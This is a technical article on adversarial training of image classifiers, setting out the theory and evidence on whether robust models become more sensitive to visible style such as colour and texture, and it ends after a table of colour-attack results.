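# Adversarial training and classifiers' sensitivity to visible style

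## Adversarial training, style and three versions of the claim

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture as a grid of numbers and return a label such as "frog" or "aeroplane". Anyone who can compute how the output depends on each pixel can add a pattern, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network label a photograph of a frog as an aeroplane. An input altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly, is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, researchers train the network on many such images with their correct labels until the faint patterns mostly stop working.

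That leaves open which features the network uses afterwards. One worry is that a classifier that can no longer use features invisible to people will rely more on visible ones, including colours and surface textures that have little to do with what the object is. This worry has several versions, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make its average loss small. The loss L is a score for how wrong the network is on one image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added an attacker to this picture. For each image x with label y, the attacker may add any perturbation δ from an allowed set S, and picks the one that raises the loss most. Training then looks for the weights θ that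 do best in spite of this:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the allowed set, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the image back into the set if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the resulting image as if it were an ordinary one.

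The set S is the threat model, usually defined by a budget ε and a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single number in the image may change by more than ε. Digital images store each pixel as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, which are often rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget on the rescaled values is 8/255, which allows a green value of 140 on the original scale to end up anywhere from 132 to 148. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the overall size of the perturbation, but the attacker can concentrate it or spread it out. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the rescaled values lets the attacker change one of those numbers by half its range, or all of them by about 2.3 levels out of 255.

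On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' largest network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255, it correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat and makes the network only partly robust.

The formula does not include changes outside S. Recolouring a frog from green to blue might take a pixel from (60, 140, 50) to (50, 60, 140), which changes two of its three values by 80 and 90 levels, at least ten times the usual budget. Adversarial training of this kind therefore does not directly constrain how the network treats the blue frog. Mądry and colleagues noted this limitation and called broader notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research.

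### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the most influential explanation of why faint patterns work. They argue that many of the patterns are real regularities in the data that people don't see, and that these also predict the label on new images.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if a correlation survives the attacker's best effort:

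$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in S} \; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test, because a perturbation within the budget can reverse it. Nothing in ordinary training favours one kind of feature over the other, whereas adversarial training penalises the non-robust kind.

Visibility is not part of these definitions, and colour can be a robust or a non-robust feature. Suppose photographs of frogs are on average 90 levels greener than photographs of aeroplanes. An attacker who can shift every value by 8 levels cannot close that gap, so greenness is a robust feature. If the difference were 5 levels, the same attacker could reverse it, and greenness would be non-robust.

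To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that keep, as nearly as they could manage, only one kind of feature. For the "robust" set they took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it had to the original. The altered image received the original's label. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacker. As a control they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the guide. They tested every network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with these results:

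| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, "non-robust" images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data gave a fair amount of robustness, though well short of what adversarial training gives.

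In their other experiment, they perturbed each image, within the budget, until a standard network classified it as another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. A new network trained on it still got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right when the target classes were random, and 43.7% when each class always moved to the next one in the list. Guessing would give 10%. The lower figure is better evidence that the network learned from something other than visible content, because in that version the visible content of each class is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network relying on it would have scored close to zero.

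The journal *Distill* published six comments on this work in August 2019. According to the summary by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two of the commenters began as sceptics and reproduced the mislabelled-set result. One of the two, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that traces of robust features leak into the random-target set. A linear classifier that used only robust features learned enough from that set to score 23.5%. On the fixed-shift set the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can also learn to generalise from a completely mislabelled set of unmodified images, which makes the effect seem less specific to adversarial perturbations.

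Nakkiran (2019), the other sceptic, made the main qualification in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that fool one network but not a group of similar networks. At a size of 8/255, these perturbations fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD perturbations fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the relabelled perturbed images learned almost nothing about real images, reaching 2.5% accuracy on them, against 23.7% with PGD. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single trained network and carry no useful feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such bugs exist and said they had never meant to rule them out. Their thesis was that fixing the bugs would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

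*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many attacks exploit bugs in a single network rather than features that networks share. It checks whether each successful attack on one network also changes the outputs of four others, trained the same way from different starting points. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks at 3/255 barely affected the other four. At 8/255, the budget that most of this literature uses, the figure was 0.2%, so attacks on standard networks at that budget overwhelmingly exploit shared features.

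Crawford and colleagues also reproduced the mislabelled-set results (62.0% and 33.4%), but the "robust" dataset did not replicate as well. A network trained on it kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues attribute it to non-robust features re-entering the dataset, because the images that contain robust features also contain non-robust ones. This fits a hypothesis from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) that many non-robust features are small, highly predictive pieces of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the distinction between invisible and visible features is less sharp than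 the two names suggest.

### What counts as style

Style here means visible properties such as colour, tone and texture that can change while the object stays the same. In a photograph of a green frog on a lily pad, recolouring the frog blue, giving the picture a warm evening tone or replacing the frog's skin with brushstrokes would change the style. Stretching the frog's body until it looks like a lizard's would change its shape, and putting the frog in a desert would change the background. A perturbation of 8/255 changes none of these in a way most people would notice.

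Visual cues overlap in real images. Background and colour are easy to confuse because a frog and the pond behind it can both be green. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues mention a classifier that might associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label other green pictures as frogs. Tinting the whole photograph cannot show whether a classifier relies on the background or on the frog's skin. Texture and shape overlap as well. Zhang and Zhu (2019) compared these two cues using altered test images in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, and they say that a perfect separation is impossible. Imperceptible noise can also overlap with colour. Nakkiran points out that a perturbation meant to change a classifier's label from dog to aeroplane may well make the picture slightly bluer, since aeroplanes usually appear against sky.

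Definitions of style also differ between papers. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines style as the mean and variance of the activations in one layer of a network. This includes how vivid or pale the colours are, but also changes that people can hardly see or name. For some classes, colour also helps distinguish one class from another, so a lime recoloured yellow is close to being a lemon.

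### Why people expect a link

A standard network gets part of its accuracy from non-robust features, and adversarial training penalises their use. The adversarially trained network still labels 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it must rely on features that survive the perturbations. The argument for a link to style is that colour and texture could be such features, because they are large, visible and predictive.

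The argument is reasonable but has several gaps. Some of the lost weight may not move to other features at all, as the fall in accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% suggests. Crawford and colleagues find that adversarial training also protects against bugs, so part of the gain in robustness comes from removing bugs, which frees no predictive weight for other features. A network with 45.8% accuracy under attack also still relies on some non-robust features. The largest gap is that shape is visible too, and nothing in the argument implies that the weight should move to style rather than shape. Proofs that weight can move to visible features exist for simple models, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens in a real network and which features gain.

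### Persistence, increase and shift

The persistence claim is that robust models are still fooled by style changes. It can be tested with one robust model and a set of style changes that don't fool people, and it holds if the model makes many new errors. Xu and colleagues searched for damaging style changes and reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy to 1.25%. A result in this direction is expected, because most recolourings lie far outside the budget. Protection against pixel changes still has some value here, though, since Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) found in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* that some robustness carries over between pixel attacks and recolouring attacks.

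The increase claim is that style changes fool robust models more than comparable standard models. This comparison is easy to get wrong because robust models start from lower accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recolouring takes a standard model from 95% to 60% and a robust one from 87% to 58%. The robust model's lower final accuracy seems to support the claim, but its accuracy fell by 29 points against the standard model's 35, which is evidence against it. To address this, Zhang and Zhu counted only images that a model had classified correctly before the change. They also added a deliberately undertrained standard network whose clean accuracy was about as low as that of the robust models.

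A 1.25% score under a style attack does not by itself show that adversarial training increases sensitivity to style, though it is often read that way, because a standard model might do just as badly. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports a case where sensitivity persists without increasing. Reversing the colours of test images lowered accuracy by about the same amount in robust and standard models.

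The shift claim holds that adversarial training moves a model's reliance from imperceptible features to visible ones, which include shape as well as style. Supporting it requires evidence that the model relies less on imperceptible features and more on visible ones. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that reliance on imperceptible features falls. They repeated the fixed-shift experiment with perturbations aimed at a robust model, and the new network scored only 5.8% on the true labels but 65.5% on the shifted ones. The perturbations carried little predictive information, so the network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels. This result doesn't show which visible features a robust model favours. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) describes robust models as more biased towards simple features, shape and colour, than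 towards texture. If that is right, reliance on colour and reliance on texture move in opposite directions, and quoting only the colour finding or only the texture finding would lead to opposite conclusions about the increase claim.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating sensitivity with reliance. A model is sensitive to style if its output changes when the style changes, and it relies on style if style carries weight in its decision. For example, suppose a toy classifier uses three cues, each counting +1 when it points to "frog" and −1 when it points away. The classifier multiplies each cue by a weight and answers "frog" if the total is positive. Recolouring the frog blue flips only the colour cue.

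| Classifier | Weight on hidden pattern | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Total, green frog | Total, blue frog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Robust, hidden weight vanishes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust, hidden weight goes to shape | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Robust, hidden weight goes to colour | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The shift claim is true of all three robust classifiers, at least in the sense that visible cues make up a larger share of the total weight. Only the last one mislabels the blue frog. The classifier whose hidden weight vanishes has the same weight on colour as before, and recolouring reduces its margin by 2 points, as it does for the standard classifier. But the remaining margin is so small that adding a slight blur could make it mislabel the image. An experimenter would record more style errors than for the standard classifier,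 and might conclude that adversarial training had made it rely more on colour.

Accuracy tests can also mislead in the other direction. The standard classifier relies on colour but still labels the blue frog correctly, so a count of errors would miss that reliance. A model can also be sensitive to recolouring without using colour itself to choose a label. Painting the frog the exact green of the lily pad makes its outline disappear, so a classifier that uses only outlines will fail.

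## Theory of when training moves weight to visible features

Linear models, which add up weighted features as the toy frog classifier did, are the simplest models for working out where adversarial training moves weight. They are poor substitutes for an image classifier, but the strongest attack on them has an exact formula, so the weights that training favours can be calculated.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) gives the analysis that bears most directly on style. It divides the input into core features, which determine the label, and spurious features, which only correlate with the label in the training data. For a frog, body shape would be core and the pond's green color would be spurious. The paper's theorem covers spurious features of any kind, so it applies to style only where style is spurious.

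### The adversarial loss of a linear model

The model predicts a number instead of a class. The input X is a list of features with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance Σ, and the output is

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$$

where W is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights θ^opt are zero on every spurious feature, so someone who knows the core features learns nothing more from the spurious ones. Ordinary training minimises the average squared error, and with unlimited data it finds θ^opt. A standard model in this setting therefore puts no weight on spurious features.

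Adversarial training instead minimises the squared error after the worst perturbation δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\,(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle)^2\Big]$$

Write r for the error on the unaltered input, Y − ⟨X, θ⟩. The perturbation changes it to r − ⟨δ, θ⟩, so the attacker's best move is to make ⟨δ, θ⟩ as large as possible, with the opposite sign to r. Hölder's inequality caps its size at ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some permitted δ always reaches the cap. The q norm is called the dual of the p norm. The worst squared error is therefore (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)², and its average is

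$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + 2\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\,\mathbb{E}|r| + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$$

Since X and W are Gaussian, r is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

The average of r² is σ². The average of |r| is c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, a standard fact about Gaussian variables. This gives σ² + 2c₁εσ‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q². Splitting the first term into c₁²σ² and c₂σ², with c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.363, completes the square:

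$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma^2 + \big(c_1\sigma + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The loss now depends on both the ordinary error σ and the size of the weights. Training trades a somewhat larger error for smaller weights, so θ^opt is no longer the best choice. The threat model affects the loss only through q, which determines how the size of the weights is measured. Against an ℓ2 attacker, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Against an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of their absolute values, and against an ℓ1 attacker it is the largest absolute value.

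Only the averaging depends on the Gaussian assumption. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dual-norm expression for each example in a finite training set and extends it to the losses common in classification.

### A worked example with two features

In one example, a core feature and a style feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and ε is 0.5.

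With weights (1, 0), the only error is noise, so σ² = 0.01. With the even split (0.5, 0.5), σ² = 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.06. The weights (1, 0) are therefore better when there is no attacker.

Under an ℓ2 attack, the weights (1, 0) have norm 1 and a loss of 0.004 + (0.080 + 0.5)² ≈ 0.340. The even split has norm 0.707 and a loss of 0.022 + (0.195 + 0.354)² ≈ 0.323. The split is less accurate, but its loss is lower because its smaller norm reduces the effect of the attack.

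Under an ℓ∞ attack, both choices have norm 1, so the split has no smaller norm to offset its larger error. Its loss is 0.022 + (0.195 + 0.5)² ≈ 0.505, compared with 0.340 for (1, 0).

If the style feature is three times as large and the budget is unchanged, a style weight of 0.167 has the same effect on predictions as 0.5 had before, so the norm of the equivalent split falls to 0.667. Its loss becomes 0.022 + (0.195 + 0.333)² ≈ 0.301, so the split now has a lower loss than (1, 0) even under ℓ∞.

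Neither choice minimises any of the attacked losses. The table adds two choices that come closer. In the last column, the style weight is a third of the one listed.

| Weights (core, style) | No attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ∞ attack, style three times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.060 | 0.323 | 0.505 | 0.301 |
| (0.93, 0) | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
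| (0.7, 0.25) | 0.028 | 0.264 | 0.379 | 0.285 |

The fourth row shows that using style helps under ℓ2. Its model, (0.7, 0.25), is close to the true ℓ2 minimum and well below the lowest value any model that ignores style can reach. The first two rows alone would not show this, because the best model that ignores style, (0.93, 0), narrowly beats the even split. Under ℓ∞ at equal scale, (0.93, 0) is close to optimal.

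### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ2 attacker spends the whole budget on them. Spurious features predict less well, but because the attacker is leaving them alone, the model does better by using them a little. The attacker then has to divide the budget. An ℓ∞ attacker doesn't have to divide it, because the budget allows a change of ε in every feature at once. If the model uses a second feature, the attacker can perturb that one too without perturbing the first any less.

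Under ℓ2, the penalty on weights a and b is √(a² + b²), which hardly changes as b moves from zero to a small value. In the two-feature example, any positive correlation is therefore enough for training to put some weight on style, whatever the style feature's scale. This stops only when the budget is so large that the best model sets every weight to zero, a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues also derive for finite data.

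Under ℓ∞ perturbations, each unit of weight adds the same penalty on every feature, so training puts weight where it reduces error fastest. Starting from the best core-only model, a unit of style weight reduces error faster than a unit of core weight only if the correlation times the style feature's scale relative to the core feature's exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the style feature must be more than about 1.11 times as large as the core feature.

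Moayeri and colleagues computed the weights for a model with two core features and three spurious ones, and measured the spurious features' share of the squared weights. With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers, this share rose with the attack budget. With an ℓ∞ attacker, spurious features gained weight only after they were scaled up. In the ℓ1 case, the share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, which would be 60% here. This happens because the attack's effect depends only on the largest weight, so training pushes all the weights towards the same size. These findings come from numerical minimisation and the game argument. The theorem supplies the loss and shows that it is convex, which makes the minimum easy to find.

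Breaking the correlation between core and spurious features at test time consistently reduced performance more for a model that could use all features than for one restricted to core features, even in cases where the first model had performed better before the change.

In images, colour is a large-scale feature if classes differ in average colour by tens of levels. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is too small to remove that difference, and on CIFAR-10 an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves the average green value by at most 4 levels. A fine texture with a contrast of a few levels is a small-scale feature. The ℓ∞ condition could hold for colour and fail for texture in the same model, which is a reason not to treat style as a single feature.

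### Similar effects without an attacker

Ribeiro and colleagues show that ℓ2 adversarial training resembles ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights and tends to shrink the weights and spread them out. ℓ∞ adversarial training resembles the Lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training and the Lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports a similar effect in classifiers of handwritten digits, where adversarial training left weight on a few pixels strongly correlated with the label, while ordinary training also used very weakly correlated ones.

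The connection to ridge regression allows a check on the ℓ2 result. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ridge regression with core and spurious features and no attacker. It measures reliance on the spurious features by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, such as swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the blue background, and testing how closely the output still tracks the original label. Without a penalty, reliance averages zero. It rises as the penalty grows, then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the weights. Under the paper's conditions, reliance is still rising at the penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary test data, so tuning for accuracy does not remove it.

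They also find that models rely more on spurious features whose variation is concentrated in a few high-variance directions. When they evened out the variation of the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 pictures of boats and trucks, the models relied less on the backgrounds. This fits the emphasis on scale, but here scale matters under an ℓ2 penalty, and the two-feature example needed no threshold under that penalty.

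A bigger problem for the increase claim is that standard training may already rely on spurious features. In Moayeri and colleagues' model, standard training puts zero weight on them, so any reliance after adversarial training counts as an increase. But Bombari and Mondelli trained a small neural network with more parameters than data, and it relied on spurious features even with almost no penalty. They prove why this happens in a related model whose first layer stays random. With enough parameters, that model behaves like ridge regression with a penalty that nobody added.

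Ribeiro and colleagues go further for linear models with more parameters than examples. They show that, below a certain attack budget, adversarial training finds the weights with the smallest dual norm among those that fit the data perfectly. For an ℓ2 attacker, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same weights, so adversarial training changes nothing, however much the model relies on spurious features. Modern image classifiers also have more parameters than training images, so carrying over the zero baseline is risky.

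### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce spurious reliance

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that some ℓ∞-trained image models seemed to rely less on backgrounds than standard models did, and that their theory does not explain this. In the theory, a standard model puts no weight on spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce that weight.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, start from a standard classifier that already uses the spurious feature. The two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, and the core feature is Gaussian with mean μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature has mean ±μ₂, whose sign matches the label with probability ζ, the strength of the correlation. If the spurious feature were the background in photos of birds, ζ = 0.95 would mean that 95 birds in 100 appear on the expected background.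 The core feature is noisy, so the spurious one adds information about the label, and the best linear classifier for the training data uses both.

Each feature also has a separability

$$m_n = \mu_n^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

which measures how far apart its two clusters lie relative to their spread. A large value means that the feature is easy to classify.

Adversarial training recomputes the attack after every update, which makes it hard to analyse. Wang and colleagues study a two-stage version instead. They fit a classifier to clean data, shift every training example by ε in the direction that most worsens this classifier's performance, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data. They then compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature is uninformative, so the one that relies on it less should do better.

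When the features have unit variance and no correlation within a class, the second classifier's weights are proportional to

$$\big(\mu_1-\epsilon\,\delta_1,\;\; c\,\mu_2-\epsilon\,\delta_2\big)$$

δ₁ and δ₂ give the direction of the shift, and c, which depends on ζ, the separabilities and the perturbation, discounts the spurious feature. Under ℓ∞, the entries of δ are +1 or −1, so both weights shrink by the same ε and the smaller one loses a larger share. For example, if the core weight is 1 and the spurious weight is 0.5, subtracting 0.1 from each leaves 0.9 and 0.4, and the core-to-spurious ratio rises from 2 to 2.25. If the starting weights are swapped, the spurious feature gains instead. An ℓ2 shift is proportional to the weights, so it leaves their ratio unchanged. The shift is only part of the effect, because c also changes, but it may explain why ℓ∞ perturbations would strengthen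 whichever feature already dominates.

The full calculation is consistent with that account. Both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations can increase reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce that reliance when the correlation is moderate, over a wide range of separabilities, or when the correlation is strong but the core feature is easier to classify. The ℓ2 results show no consistent region of improvement. Wang and colleagues also ran adversarial training with a fresh perturbation at each step and found the same pattern as in the two-stage version.

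I would be cautious about applying these conditions to images, because all the classifiers are linear and all the data is synthetic, with only two input dimensions in the experiments. The main calculation uses ε = 0.01 with class means between 0.5 and 3, so the perturbation is at most 2% of the distance from the midpoint to a class mean.

The analysis uses a single-step perturbation, and Wang and colleagues say that separability is hard to measure in real images. With unit variances, a feature whose class means are further apart is both larger and easier to separate, so the calculation cannot distinguish the effects of scale and separability. This matters for photographs, where colour may well be both large and noisy.

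### Features that share the same pixels

Both analyses assume that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input. Moayeri and colleagues list this as a limitation in their appendix and give colour as an example of a feature that breaks the assumption. They defend it for backgrounds and stray objects, which have their own pixels. It doesn't hold for a frog's outline, skin colour and skin texture, which all come from the same pixels.

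In the two-feature example, suppose that the core and style features are both weighted sums of the same pixels, and that their overlap is the cosine of the angle between their pixel weights. At an overlap of 0, an ℓ2 attacker has to divide the budget, as before. At an overlap of 1, every perturbation of one feature perturbs the other equally, so spreading the weight gives no protection. In between, style gets weight only if its correlation with the core feature exceeds the overlap. With a correlation of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.5, the best weights are about 0.82 for the core feature and 0.12 for style, which is roughly half the weight style had without overlap. The ℓ2 mechanism still operates but is weaker, so the results for backgrounds probably overstate the effect for the object's own colour or texture.

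*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes a different kind of overlap, in which many non-robust features are small pieces of robust patterns, as a dog's nose is part of the whole dog. To test this hypothesis, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained classifiers on relabelled adversarial examples like those of Ilyas and colleagues, then tested them on images built to preserve only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifiers should have done no better than chance.

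On CIFAR-10 they scored 21% to 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, with a fixed wrong label for each class, they scored only 11% to 14%. On a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, the stricter version gave 22% to 24%, about twice the chance level. The evidence for entanglement is therefore modest on CIFAR-10 and clearer on the ImageNet set. It also depends on how pure the test images are, and later work by Crawford and colleagues suggests that non-robust features end up back in images of this kind.

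This experiment concerns robust and non-robust features, not core and spurious ones, so it does not contradict the 2022 theorem. But it complicates the idea that adversarial training moves weight from one group of features to another. If training weakens the response to the texture of a dog's nose and strengthens the response to the whole dog, weight has moved from a small part of the object to the whole object, without any new reliance on style.

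More recent work looks for entanglement between features inside the network. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then partly activates others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports about twice as much of this interference in non-robust models as in robust ones. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a toy model's accuracy under attack fell steadily as it represented more features per dimension, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the model had enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Adversarial training may thus reduce the overlap between features, in which case treating them as separate would be more accurate for robust models than for standard ones.

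### Consequences for persistence, increase and shift

The persistence claim requires only a non-zero weight on style. In the worked example, moving style by two standard deviations changes the prediction of the ℓ2-trained model with weights (0.7, 0.25) by 0.5, compared with 0.37 for the worst perturbation within the budget. However, persistence is not inevitable, because an ℓ∞-trained model in the same example ignores style completely unless the style feature is large enough.

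The theory gives conditions under which adversarial training would increase reliance on spurious style, but doesn't settle whether it does so in general. The increase should be larger under ℓ2 training than under ℓ∞ training, and larger for large-scale cues such as overall colour than for faint textures. ℓ∞ training may even reduce this reliance where the core feature is easy to learn. Moayeri and colleagues did find a stronger effect for ℓ2 in their tests on image backgrounds. However, the size of any increase depends on how much the standard model already relied on style, and in the linear theory with unlimited data, that initial reliance is zero.

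The 2022 theorem gives limited support to the claim that adversarial training shifts weight from faint patterns to visible features, because its model contains no imperceptible features. In that model, weight moves from core features to spurious ones. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) addresses the shift away from faint patterns. It proves, for a neural network on structured data, that adversarial training strengthens robust features and suppresses non-robust ones.

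*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) shows the suppression in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Thirty features had an amplitude of 6 and seventy an amplitude of 0.2. Under ℓ2 adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the seventy small features at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100. The thirtyfold difference in amplitude makes this an easy case. The network also had no labels to predict, so the result provides little evidence about which surviving features a classifier would use more.

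None of these models separates shape from style. Training moves weight to a dog's outline and to its coat colour in the same way if the two features are equally large and equally predictive.

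## Colour attacks on robust and standard models

A colour attack changes the colours in a test photograph, while leaving every object in place, until the classifier mislabels it. Running the same attack on a robust and a standard model should show which is more easily fooled by colour changes. Published results disagree on which model that is, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how much each attack is allowed to change the colours.

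### Shifting hue and saturation

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) used one of the simplest attacks of this kind. They described each pixel by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation is how colourful the pixel is, and value, their measure of brightness, is the largest of its red, green and blue levels. The attack adds one number to every pixel's hue and another to every pixel's saturation, and keeps value fixed, so the attacker controls only two numbers per image.

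The attack searches randomly for hue and saturation shifts, using only the classifier's predictions. The first try shifts the hue by a random amount and leaves saturation unchanged. Each later try draws a new hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift from a gradually widening range. The range starts small because large saturation changes look less natural. The search stops at the first wrong label or after 1,000 tries.

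On CIFAR-10, this attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7%, succeeding on the first try for more than 14% of the images. It cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust model from 87.3% to 8.4%. These results clearly support the persistence claim, provided that people still recognise the objects.

The colour attack results don't support the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style. The attack made the standard model misclassify about 94% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with about 90% for the robust model. This small difference isn't good evidence against the claim either, because the two networks have different architectures and 1,000 tries push the accuracy of both close to zero.

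A hue shift can change how bright a pixel looks even when value is fixed. Shifting the green frog pixel (60, 140, 50) by exactly one third of the hue wheel gives the blue (50, 60, 140). Value stays at 140, but a common greyscale conversion formula gives 106 for the green pixel and 66 for the blue one. The frog gets darker and its contrast with the lily pad changes, so some of the errors may come from weakened outlines rather than reliance on colour.

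### One bounded colour function

Laidlaw and Feizi proposed a more restrained attack, ReColorAdv, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. It recolours every pixel with the same function, so two pixels that start out the same green end up the same new colour. In the RGB version, no channel may change by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 levels out of 255. The attack sets the function's output at a grid of 25 × 25 × 25 colours and interpolates between them. It then adjusts the grid values by gradient descent to make the network misclassify the image, with a penalty for moving neighbouring colours in different directions.

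In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) ran ReColorAdv on several versions of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All figures are accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, ReColorAdv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
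| Standard | 94.8% | 0.4% | 89.1% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 54.5% | 81.7% | 37.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 85.0% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 31.2% |
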